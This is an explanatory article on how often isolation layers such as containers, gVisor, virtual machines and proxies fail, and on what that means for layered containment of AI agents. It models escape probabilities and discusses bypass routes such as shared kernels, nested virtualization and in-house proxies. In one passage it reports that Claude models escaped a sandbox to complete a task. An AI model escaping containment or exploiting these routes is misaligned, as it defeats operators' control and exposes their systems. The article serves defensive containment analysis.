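# How often isolation layers fail, and what that implies for layered containment of AI agents

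## What isolation layers are and how they are stacked around AI agents

An isolation layer is software or hardware meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside a set boundary. Cloud providers use these layers to separate customers' code, and web browsers use them to run unchecked code from websites. AI companies put them around agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, often writing and running code. Every kind of layer has had flaws, so engineers often place one inside another, hoping the outer layer will stop a program that gets through the inner one. How much this helps depends on how often a single layer fails and whether the layers fail independently, both of which depend on which code enforces the boundary.

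### Kernels and system calls

The kernel is the program at the core of an operating system, and it has complete control of the machine. It allocates memory and processor time, operates the disks and network cards, and keeps running programs from interfering with one another. An ordinary program can't do these things directly, so to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it makes a system call, a request for the kernel to carry out the operation.

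The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the "fundamental interface" between an application and the kernel, and lists several hundred of them. In each call, kernel code processes input that the program chose. A bug in that code can give the program the kernel's privileges, and with them access to everything on the machine. Most isolation layers narrow this interface or replace it.

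### What each kind of layer separates

A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the system but share the kernel of the host, the machine that isolates them. A process inside a container has its own files and its own list of running programs, and can appear to have the computer to itself. But *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, says that a container should package only the application's own programs and libraries. The host's kernel supplies the rest, so an escape has to get through that kernel.

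Administrators can reduce the kernel's exposure with a filter that blocks the system calls an application does not need, and Chandramouli and colleagues recommend listing the allowed calls for each container. Such lists are hard to fit to each application, and the documentation of gVisor, an open-source isolation program that began at Google, points out that a filter loose enough to suit most applications leaves most of the kernel exposed. It describes even a filtered program as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor's developers are promoting an alternative, but the problem does not depend on their word, because the same kernel both serves the program and guards against it. An operating-system sandbox, which restricts a single program on a user's own machine, relies on the host kernel in the same way.

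The alternative is a user-space kernel, a program that handles an isolated program's system calls so that few of them reach the host kernel. It runs as an ordinary program, without the host kernel's powers. gVisor's version, called the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in Go, a programming language that prevents the most common kinds of memory error. For example, when an isolated process requests its own ID number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for that sandbox and returns it, and the host kernel never receives the call. When a request does need the host, the Sentry either makes its own system call from a short permitted list or passes the job to a helper process with slightly more privileges.

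Two bodies of code, the Sentry and then the host kernel, therefore separate the program from the host. According to gVisor's documentation, they share no code, and an attacker would need a flaw in each. Graphics processors (GPUs) are an exception that matters for AI work. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, gVisor relays GPU operations to the drivers in the host kernel, so a workload that needs a GPU can again reach some of the host's code.

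A virtual machine goes further and gives the program a whole simulated computer. NIST's *Virtual Machine (VM)* includes one definition that covers the simulated hardware, guest operating system and applications together. The guest has its own complete kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel controls only the guest. To get out of the guest, it has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host and each other. Certain events make the processor suspend the guest and pass control to the hypervisor, and gVisor's documentation describes these events as the only way out.

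On Linux, the hypervisor commonly consists of KVM, which is part of the host kernel, and a separate program, often QEMU, which emulates the disks, network cards and other devices that the guest uses. QEMU is large, with more than 1.4 million lines of code according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020).

That size led engineers to build the microVM, a virtual machine that emulates very few devices and so leaves less code open to attack. Amazon's version, Firecracker, had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, some 96% fewer than QEMU. Its engineers left out the USB ports, displays, speakers and microphones that short-lived cloud jobs never use, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it also omits graphics and direct access to hardware. The line-count comparison somewhat overstates the microVM's advantage, because it covers only the code that emulates devices.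 Firecracker and QEMU both rely on KVM in this arrangement, so a flaw in KVM could affect either one. Line counts are also only a rough guide to how many flaws a program contains.

A browser sandbox is a restricted process in which the browser runs code from web pages. The browser removes most of that process's access to the operating system before any page code runs. When a page needs more access, the restricted process sends a request to a browser process with greater privileges. The boundary therefore consists of those privileged processes, the operating system's kernel and the device's graphics drivers, and it can depend on code that the browser maker may not have written. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a Google review of attacks seen in 2025, found that all of that year's browser sandbox escapes went through components of the underlying operating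 system or hardware, and that none was generic to the sandbox itself.

### CVEs, zero-days and escapes

Any estimate of how often these boundaries fail has to start from published flaws. The main public catalogue of them is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each entry, also called a CVE, gives one known flaw a common reference number. The CVE programme authorises organisations to assign these numbers, and the organisation is often the maker of the faulty product.

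The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw that lets a guest crash its host qualifies, and so does one that lets it take the host over. The number of CVEs for a hypervisor is therefore not the number of ways out of it. Some of the other rules also affect what a count means:

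- Products that contain the same faulty code share a single CVE.
- An insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability. A well-documented risky setting that an authorised user switched on should not.
- Flaws in software that was never publicly available should not get a CVE at all, so tools that an AI company writes for its own use can fail without leaving a trace in the catalogue.

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers use, or could use, before the software's maker has a fix. Charrier and colleagues count only flaws that were maliciously exploited in the real world before a public patch was available. They tracked 90 of these across all types of software in 2025, and they caution that the figure reflects only what people detected and disclosed. Counts like this miss flaws that their finders keep secret and never visibly use.

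An escape is an event in which a program crosses an isolation layer without permission, whereas a CVE describes a flaw. Official definitions of escape tend to cover one type of layer each. NIST defines *Escape* as breaking out of a guest operating system to reach the hypervisor, other guests or the host. MITRE D3FEND, a reference work on computer defence, describes the same thing for containers as *Escape to Host*. The broader definition above is more useful when layers are nested, because a program that breaks out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine has escaped even though the virtual machine still contains it.

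### Why agents run inside such layers

An agent that can run code can do whatever its surroundings permit, including things that nobody requested. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), which describes the isolation around the company's Claude models, splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access as the agents become more useful.

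Human approval has been a weak check on agents' actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network, and users approved roughly 93% of the requests. They paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic later added an automatic classifier to handle some approvals, but it misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should catch. Isolation works without judging each action. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether the trouble starts with a careless user, an outside attacker or a model looking for a shortcut. Anthropic reports that Claude models have taken such shortcuts, escaping a sandbox to finish a task.

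Anthropic's products use three isolation designs. When Claude runs code for a claude.ai user, it does so on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, with a file system that lasts for one session. This design must protect Anthropic's infrastructure, and each user's data from other users. The boundary consists of gVisor's Sentry and then the server's kernel.

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where a programming agent needs access to real files. Anthropic therefore used an operating-system sandbox, built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets the agent read files, restricts writing to its workspace, and blocks network access by default. With the sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%. This barrier is lighter than the others because the user's own kernel enforces it and a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each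 command. Anthropic justifies this choice by noting that the typical user is a developer who can read a command and judge it.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for it, with its own Linux kernel. The guest can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selected and a settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the guest, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control program to the host and left only the code the agent executes inside the guest. Of the design's six main isolation mechanisms, only the two that operate outside the guest kernel would survive an agent that gained full control of the guest, so the number of mechanisms alone is a poor measure of containment. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

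### Where the idea of layered containment came from

The proposal to put AI systems inside several layers of isolation predates today's AI agents. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Developers would test such a system to learn whether it was safe, but testing a capable enough system could itself be dangerous. The paper gives the example of a program trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. The program learns to exploit bugs in the game, then bugs in the software that imitates the game console, and each exploit earns it a far higher score. By then it is running code on a real server, and it can get that far by pursuing a higher score, without any wish to escape.

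Babcock and colleagues judged that no existing mechanism was enough alone, and cited CVEs in both operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines. They borrowed the principle of defence in depth from computer security, in which layers are arranged so that a system can probe an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. Intrusion detection, ideally placed in the outer layers where the system is least likely to find it, should then alert the developers so they can shut the system down before it gets further. Without detection, a system that has broken the inner layer has unlimited time to attack the next one. The paper also singles out routes through the system's outputs that bypass layers, because these reduce the effective depth of the defence.

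In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) sort containment tools into five categories: physical disconnection, restrictions built into a programming language, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. They recommend combining tools from different categories, because tools within a category tend to have similar strengths and limitations. They also advise developers to check vulnerability databases before deciding which interfaces to expose, and to use a project's security history to judge how secure it is likely to be in future.

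They found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of them could hold a smarter-than-human system. They class virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes as "light" containment, which is practical for everyday use but unlikely to suffice against a superintelligence. All three of Anthropic's designs fall in that class. Both papers make a qualitative case for layers, which gives a reason to expect that a second layer helps but does not by itself justify multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

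### The example stack

Putting numbers on the question requires a definite arrangement. The example stack is a simple one, a composite of common practice and no particular company's product. An agent's code runs in a container, the container runs in a virtual machine, and the virtual machine runs on a Linux host. The only permitted way out is a package proxy, a server that fetches published software packages for the agent. It has these boundaries:

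- **Container:** the code at the boundary is the guest's kernel, also Linux. A program that crosses it controls the virtual machine.
- **Virtual machine:** the code at the boundary is the hypervisor, here KVM in the host kernel together with QEMU. A program that crosses it has reached the host.
- **Package proxy:** the code at the boundary is the proxy software and its list of permitted destinations. A program that gets past these limits has reached the outside network.

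To reach the host through the layers, an agent must escape both the container and the virtual machine, one after the other. The proxy is a separate service outside the boundary that the agent is permitted to use, so ordinary use of it is not an escape. But a flaw in the proxy could let the agent out without breaching either the container or the virtual machine. gVisor's *Security Model* warns more generally that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network.

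The proxy is also the part with the least public data on vulnerabilities. Linux, KVM and QEMU have years of published CVEs, but a proxy that a company wrote for itself may have none, however many flaws it contains. Anthropic's experience suggests that this missing data matters, because its hypervisors and gVisor proved dependable and the part that failed was a proxy it had built itself.

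## The argument that failure probabilities multiply

The numerical case for nesting isolation layers is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If a program must cross all n layers to escape, and each layer fails independently with probability p, the whole stack fails with probability pⁿ. Three layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand.

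### The product rule

The layers can differ in strength. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies each layer's probability of failure. By this formula, a layer that fails half the time and one that fails a tenth of the time would fail together 5% of the time.

Layers fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next one fails. Suppose that in the example stack the container and the virtual machine each fail with probability 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.01, which is right only if one in ten of the agents that escape the container also escape the virtual machine. If half of them do, the stack fails with probability 0.05, five times as often.

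Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare fully independent failures with perfectly correlated ones. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is still 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai are writing about ways to make AI models behave safely, not about software isolation, but the arithmetic is the same. They also note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both invoke defence in depth in their published approaches to safety.

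Multiplying failure probabilities can understate the risk that an AI escapes, because a more capable AI is better at defeating every layer. An agent that has just broken out of a container is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to break out of a virtual machine too. If failures were independent, even mediocre layers could combine into a strong barrier, since the AI has to defeat all of them. Against a superintelligent system, failures might be almost completely correlated, and the stack would then be about as strong as its strongest layer.

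Extra layers could help even then, because a program inside them may not know which layers surround it or how they work, and it may get only one try before its developers shut it down. But these reasons don't show that n layers, each with failure probability p, would all fail with probability pⁿ.

### Repeated attempts

AI companies run their agents many times, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds is only part of the risk. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, derived a formula for a defender who faces several separate attackers. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, applies it to repeated attempts:

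L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Here N is the number of attempts and L is the probability that at least one succeeds. One attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ, so it fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, so L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

With three layers and p = 0.1, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.001. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If p is 0.01 instead, the same 1,000 attempts give about 0.1%. The formula gives these values for a few other cases:

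| Stack | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, p = 0.1 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 layers, p = 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 layers, p = 0.01 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

When the risk is small, L is roughly N × pⁿ. At p = 0.1, each extra layer therefore lets the defender withstand ten times as many attempts at the same risk. Lohn optimistically concludes that a few more defences can make up for an exponential increase in attacks. In one of the paper's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by any of five attackers to 0.1%.

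That optimism doesn't apply well to agent sandboxes, because few have close to ten layers. The example stack has two layers between the agent and the host, and at p = 0.1 a hundred independent attempts would probably be enough to get through both. Lohn also acknowledges that defences can cost money and slow people's work, which limits how many anyone will add.

Giving every layer the same p is a cautious simplification, because for a given average failure probability, a breach is most likely when the layers are equally strong. For example, if one layer always holds and another always fails, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives a 25% chance of a breach, but the true chance is zero.

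### What the calculation assumes

The formula is only as good as four premises:

- The defender knows each layer's p. Errors in p compound: if the true value is 0.2 and not 0.1, three layers fail eight times as often on a single attempt, and the risk over 100 attempts rises from 9.5% to about 55%. The figure also has to refer to a particular attacker and period. An estimate for an amateur over one week says little about a leading AI model over a year.
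- The layers fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and test software, calls independence "the resource that defence in depth spends".
- There is no way round the layers. gVisor's developers warn that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".
- Attempts are few, or the defender at least knows roughly how many there will be.

Engineers try to build layers that fail independently, as the argument assumes. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes a principle used at Google that a system should have two layers of protection, each requiring a different compromise to break. gVisor's developers apply it by assuming that an attacker will take over the Sentry, which shares no code with the host kernel behind it. This is good evidence of what the designers intended, but it doesn't measure how often both layers fail.

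### When attempts are separate trials

N is hard to count because an attempt is a new trial only if it differs from the earlier ones. Lohn observes that a defence that held against a technique the first time will typically hold again if the attacker repeats it. Large automated attacks on a given target, such as those by worms and botnets, therefore tend to all succeed or all fail.

This is because p partly expresses uncertainty about whether the software contains a flaw the attacker can use. If it contains none, repeating the attack won't create one. A thousand identical attempts on three layers at p = 0.1 would therefore leave the risk close to 0.1%, rather than raising it to 63%.

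A thousand runs of the same AI model probably amount to more than one independent trial but fewer than a thousand. The model's behaviour varies, so some runs may try something new, but every run draws on the same training and is likely to share blind spots. A different model comes closer to an independent trial, and so does a new version of the isolation software, which may contain new flaws. Lohn expects AI to make large-scale attacks more varied than those of today's botnets, which would bring the effective N closer to the actual number of attempts.

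An attacker that learns can do much better than one making independent attempts. Lohn models an attacker that, once it has beaten a defence, can beat it again on every later attempt, so it can work through the layers one at a time. If its chance of beating each new layer is p, it will fail n(1 − p)/p times on average before getting through n layers, or 27 times for three layers at p = 0.1. An attacker that learned nothing would need about 1,000 attempts on average.

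A fourth layer would raise those figures to 36 and 10,000. The product rule therefore applies to an attacker that starts afresh on each attempt. If the attacker remembers earlier attempts, each layer adds to the number of attempts needed instead of multiplying it. In the most extreme case Lohn considers, each defence stops the first probe, but that probe shows the attacker how to beat the defence. Three layers then last only six attempts.

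Which case applies to an AI agent depends on how its developers run it. If every run starts in a clean sandbox and the model keeps no notes, it can't remember failures from earlier runs. But a single long run can contain many attempts, and the agent can learn from each one. It can also carry lessons between runs through saved files or further training on records of earlier runs. And if developers keep adjusting a model and retesting it inside the same layers until it stops causing trouble, they may end up selecting a model that gets past their tests without being any safer.

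A failed attempt can also end the run if someone notices it and shuts the agent down. That run then contributes one attempt, and the developers can repair the layers before the next run. An attempt that nobody notices does almost nothing to stop the agent from trying again, so the number of attempts depends heavily on detection.

### Layers in series, and layers that only look that way

Multiplication applies to layers in series, where a program has to cross every layer in turn. In the example stack, a program trying to reach the host has to cross both the container and the virtual machine. gVisor's Sentry and the Linux restrictions around it are also in series, and gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* counts something as an escape only if it has an effect beyond both.

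Settings can weaken a layer that still appears to be in place. An operator who lets a gVisor sandbox use the host's own networking exposes more of the host kernel to it. If a program then escapes through a flaw in Linux's networking code, gVisor's policy is to treat the flaw as a Linux problem and assign no gVisor CVE, even though the operator has lost most of the layer's benefit.

Several filters on one kernel are often mistaken for layers that an attacker must defeat one by one. Linux administrators can restrict a program with seccomp, SELinux and AppArmor, which each apply their own rules. But all three typically rely on checks inside the host kernel, as gVisor's documentation explains, so a program that takes over that kernel can defeat them together. The filters are still useful because any of them might stop the program from reaching the kernel flaw it needs, but they don't count as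 three more layers once the program has reached it.

On common hardware, a virtual machine inside another virtual machine only partly counts as two layers of isolation. *The Turtles Project* (Ben-Yehuda, Day and colleagues, 2010) describes an implementation of such nesting on Intel processors. Those processors, like AMD's, support only one level of hypervisor in hardware. When a hypervisor must handle an event in the innermost guest, control goes directly to the bottom hypervisor, which may then forward the event to the one in between. IBM's System z has hardware support for several levels, so each hypervisor handles the guests directly above it.

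Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with speed, describe how the innermost guest on Intel and AMD machines can trigger code in the bottom hypervisor without first breaking the middle one. A flaw in that code might let the guest bypass the middle hypervisor.

Support for nesting can also give attackers a new route to the host. Januscape, a KVM flaw made public on 6 July 2026, affects nested virtualization on Intel and AMD machines. According to *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026), a notice from Ubuntu's maker Canonical, a published demonstration crashed the host from inside a guest, and some reports claimed that a full takeover was possible. Cloud customers whose provider does not allow nesting were unaffected, and Canonical advised switching nesting off until fixes arrived. Anyone who had allowed nesting to add a layer would have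 been exposed to a flaw that they would have avoided without it.

A layer also adds no protection against an attack that bypasses it, so its failure probability in the product rule is 1 for that attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with a hypothetical insurance chatbot and made-up but plausible figures. When a user types in an instruction meant to override the chatbot's rules, the model refuses 60% of the time, a filter on incoming text catches 70% of such attempts, and a filter on the output catches half. Together they let 6% through. The same three layers let through every request for documents that the user has no right to see. Only access control on the documents helps, cutting the share of these requests that succeed to 2%.

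The package proxy in the example stack is a separate way out, not a third barrier. Suppose the container, the virtual machine and the proxy each fail independently with probability 0.1. The container and the virtual machine both fail with probability 0.01, so the chance that the agent can escape by at least one route is 1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.1), or 10.9%. Adding a third layer with the same failure probability between the agent and the host would reduce this only to 10.1%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the proxy.

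## How to turn a vulnerability record into a failure rate

The product rule needs a failure probability for each layer, and nobody publishes one. Public records list flaws and dates, which don't translate directly into a failure rate. If a hypervisor has two published escapes in a year, people twice found and announced a way out, but that doesn't mean the hypervisor failed twice in use. Whether an agent could have used either escape on a particular machine depends on how soon the operator installed the fix. An agent that was good enough at finding flaws might also have escaped through an unpublished one.

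It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- **Disclosure rate (λ):** the number of usable escapes that become public each year for one layer. An escape is usable if it works against the layer as the operator has set it up.
- **Open share (q):** the share of the time that a particular system is open to at least one disclosed escape.
- **Hidden-flaw risk (h):** the chance that a given attacker finds and uses an undisclosed escape during a stated period.

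The disclosure rate can be well above 1, so it isn't a probability. A layer's failure probability p depends on the open share q and the hidden-flaw risk h. If the attacker can use every disclosed escape and the two risks are independent, p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − h). With q at 15% and h at 5%, p is about 19%.

### Exposure to disclosed escapes

Suppose that usable escapes become public at random times, λ per year on average, and that the operator takes W years on average to fix each one. W is the mean exposure window. At any given moment, the system is open if at least one escape has come out and the operator hasn't yet fixed it. The average number of such escapes is λW. When events arrive at random and their average number is m, the chance that there are none is e^(−m), so:

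q = 1 − e^(−λW)

With two usable escapes a year and a 30-day window, λW is 2 × 30/365, or 0.164, and q is about 15%, which is about 55 days a year. Adding the two windows gives 60 days, which is slightly too many because windows sometimes overlap.

| Usable escapes per year | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| 6 | 11% | 39% | 77% |

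Only the average window matters, but one neglected fix can account for most of it. An operator who installs nine fixes after a week each and the tenth after a year has an average window of 43 days.

The open share describes a single moment, so it suits an agent that runs for an hour. An agent that runs all year can wait until the system is open. With the same two escapes a year and 30-day window, the chance that this happens at some point during the year is about 89%.

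*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) divides a flaw's life at five points: someone introduces it, someone finds it, it becomes public, a fix comes out, and the last affected machine gets the fix. For a disclosed escape, the window W runs from publication to the day this particular machine gets the fix. Measuring from the CVE's date can underestimate W. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel project automatically assigns a number only after a fix is in a supported version, so anyone who reads the public source code can see the repair before the CVE exists.

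The window can also close later than it seems, because some fixes don't work. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examines kernel security fixes that needed a second fix. Most of the failures were discovered within 50 to 200 days, but one took 1,564 days. An operator who installed the first fix promptly would have recorded a short window even though the machine remained vulnerable.

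This value of q may be too high, because an attacker who learns of a flaw still has to write an exploit, the code that makes use of it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research institute RAND, found a median development time of 22 days in a private collection of exploits. If an attacker needed that long after each disclosure, they would have a working exploit for only eight days of a 30-day window, and q would fall from 15% to about 4%. Relying on this delay would be unwise, since researchers sometimes publish a working demonstration along with the flaw, and AI models can write code much faster than people.

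### Flaws that nobody has disclosed

Installing patches quickly gives little protection against an attacker that looks for its own escapes. If f new flaws enter the code each year, and each stays for L years on average before someone fixes it, the expected number for it to find at any moment is f × L. Similarly, if 60 customers enter a shop each hour and each stays ten minutes, there are ten inside on average.

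If one new escape vulnerability enters the code each year and lasts five years on average, the code should contain about five at any time. If they enter at random, the chance that it contains none is e^(−5), or 0.7%. The code therefore almost certainly contains a hidden escape, and the risk depends on who can find it.

Let r be the chance that a given attacker finds and can use any particular hidden flaw during the period. With five flaws expected, the chance of finding at least one is h = 1 − e^(−5r), which is 5% if r is 1% and 39% if r is 10%. Nobody can measure r directly, but we can compare an attacker with public researchers. If one new flaw enters each year and the total stays at about five, then everyone who searches for flaws and reports them must together be finding about one a year. An attacker as productive as all of them combined would have a 63% chance of finding at least one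 in a year, and an attacker one hundredth as productive would have a 1% chance.

Lifetimes are easier to measure. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects and used each project's change history to estimate when the faulty code was added. They could check their estimates against 1,171 CVEs that researchers and maintainers had already traced to the changes that caused them. On average, flaws lasted 1,733 days (4.7 years) in the Linux kernel, 1,744 days in QEMU, and 758 days in Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser. Based on the Linux and QEMU averages, five years is a realistic lifetime for flaws in the example stack's container and virtual machine.

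Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw that has survived for ten years is as likely to be found in the next year as one that is a month old. The age of a piece of code is therefore poor evidence that it is free of flaws. The average lifetime also grew by about 43 days a year. These figures probably understate L, because they exclude flaws that nobody has found yet.

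In *Security Fix Dynamics*, a study of the Linux kernel's change history, Beale (2026) counted about 3,000 fixes a year for kernel CVEs in 2024 and 2025. If new flaws were entering at the same rate and lasting 4.7 years, the formula implies that the kernel contained about 14,000 of them at any moment. Very few would be escapes. But if one in 3,000 allowed a program in the example stack's container to take over the guest's kernel, one new escape would enter each year and nearly five would be present at any moment. That share is only an illustration, because the kernel's records don't separate escapes from other flaws.

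### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery studies give some idea of r because they measure how often someone else finds a flaw that one party has already found. Ablon and Bogart used rare data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They applied survival analysis because over half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown, and this method from medical statistics can account for patients who are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its first discovery, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

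This measure starts when someone privately finds the flaw, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues count from when the flaw enters the code. A flaw could go unnoticed for several years, and its finder could then use it for several more.

Outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given private stock of flaws after one year, and 40% over the full 14 years. If the flaws had been as easy to find as those with a five-year average lifetime, outsiders would have found about 18% in a year. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different software, but it fits Ablon and Bogart's suggestion that private searchers look for different flaws and use different methods. If so, a public record compiled by one kind of searcher may be a poor guide to what another kind can find.

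Flaws reported to software makers are rediscovered more often. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counts a rediscovery only when two different parties reported the same one. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate just under 8%. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. That share may be inflated, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. If so, the true rediscovery rates are higher.

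An average rediscovery rate across all flaws may also be too low for escapes, which are among the most severe flaws a layer can have. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which covers Chromium and Firefox, found that people rediscover more severe flaws more often.

### What a clean record can show

Some layers have no published escapes. Their rate may still be above zero, but the absence of escapes limits how high it can plausibly be. If escapes are published at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. Any rate above 3/T would therefore have produced at least one published escape with a probability of 95% or more. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

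If a system goes five years without an escape, we can rule out a rate above 0.6 escapes a year with 95% confidence. This is a weak bound, because at 0.6 a year and a 30-day window, the system would be open almost 5% of the time. The same rule applies to trials. If an agent tries to escape in 300 independent runs and never succeeds, its chance per run is probably below 1%. Showing that the chance is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 such runs.

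T should measure how much scrutiny a product has received rather than how long it has been on the market, because a product that nobody examines will have a clean record. Suppose a new microVM has a clean record after five years on the market but has received only as much scrutiny as KVM gets in six months. The rule then allows up to six escapes per year of KVM-level scrutiny, ten times the limit calculated from calendar time. In practice, T is a guess because no one logs the hours that researchers spend on each product.

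Test runs have a similar problem. Three hundred runs in which a model was doing its assigned work are weak evidence about a model that is trying to escape. Runs of the same model also aren't fully independent trials.

### Why CVE counts mislead

Search effort distorts every count, because a flaw enters the record only when someone finds it. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that discovery rates may not fall over time, and that any fall may come from people searching less rather than from flaws running out. They argue that vulnerability lifetimes depend less on search effort than counts do. A product with a long list of CVEs may be badly written, or it may be popular with researchers. Comparing two products by their CVE counts is close to worthless unless both have had similar scrutiny.

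Many fixes also go out without any mention of security. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at 832 CVEs in Maven, a large repository of Java packages, and classed 361 of the fixes as silent. The sample included only flaws with CVEs, so it missed any that were fixed silently and never given one. Silent fixes are normal practice in the Linux kernel, where the security team doesn't identify, mark or announce security fixes, according to Linux Kernel Monkey Log's *Linux CVE assignment process*. A separate team assigns CVEs afterwards.

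Silent fixes lower the apparent disclosure rate. They also leave operators who wait for a CVE before updating vulnerable to anyone who reads the code changes, while operators who install every release get the fix early. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) reports that for gVisor, the gap between the fix and the CVE has been most of a year.

A change in numbering policy can affect a CVE count more than anything else. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project began assigning CVE numbers to its own flaws. It had issued none before, and became the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know*. The increase came from the project's numbering policy, not from the kernel becoming more dangerous. Its developers reason that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so the numbering team gives a CVE to any bug fix it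 identifies. The Linux kernel documentation describes the team as "overly cautious".

CVEs can also arrive in bursts. In July 2026 the Linux kernel project published 432 in about 31 hours, seven weeks' worth at its 2024 and 2025 pace. In the mailing-list post *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Gutmann (2026) asked whether this was part of a "malicious compliance approach", in which developers follow rules so literally that they defeat the rules' purpose. Whatever the motive, a graph of kernel CVEs that spans February 2024 combines counts made under two different policies, so its slope can't serve as a failure rate.

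A single CVE can also cover several flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention one for mistakes that developers introduced into several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers in five changes over eight years.

Most kernel CVEs don't matter to a given system, because the kernel's source code covers far more hardware and features than one machine uses. According to the kernel documentation, large numbers of CVEs won't apply to a given user, and the kernel's developers don't try to work out which ones do. Some flaws also require a setting that not every operator chooses. Januscape, for example, required nested virtualization. The λ in the formula counts only flaws that work against a specific configuration, so two operators of the same hypervisor can have different rates. To get λ from a CVE list, an operator has to check each entry against the settings in use.

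The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual measure of severity, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could use it and how much harm would follow. A score of 9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack, so the score can't be used in the product rule. Ablon and Bogart also found that CVE entries were sometimes incomplete or inaccurate about severity. It is also unclear how severity relates to lifetime. People rediscover severe browser flaws more often, which should shorten their lives, but *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) reviews a study of Android that found more severe flaws lived longer.

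Estimates of λ are too high when vulnerability numbers are assigned broadly and too low when vulnerabilities are fixed silently or held privately. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, so the result should be reported as a range. If the evidence allows anything from 0.5 to 6 usable escapes a year, a 30-day window gives an open share between 4% and 39%.

### When AI systems do the searching

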